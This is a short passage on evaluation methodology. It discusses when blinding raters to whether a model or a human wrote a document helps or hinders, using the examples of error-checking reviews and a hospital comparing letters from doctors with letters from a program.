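Routine work often involves no comparison between sources for blinding to protect. If an employee's job is to catch errors in a model's reports before customers receive them, hiding the fact that a model wrote them would mainly make the errors harder to find. When the same reports are used both to compare sources and to catch errors, raters can score them blind and lock the scores before the sources are revealed for a targeted error check. Errors found in that check should go into a separate record, because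 reviewers who know the source may search one side's reports more thoroughly.

Anand, Norrie and colleagues (2020), in *Fool's gold*, warn that blinding can make medical studies unnecessarily complex or produce results that no longer answer the clinical question. The hospital choosing between letters from doctors and letters from a program faces the second problem. Blinded ratings would show which letters patients find clearer when they don't know the author. But if every letter from the program will carry a notice that a program wrote it, the hospital also needs to know how patients react when they see the notice, which it can learn only by showing it to them.
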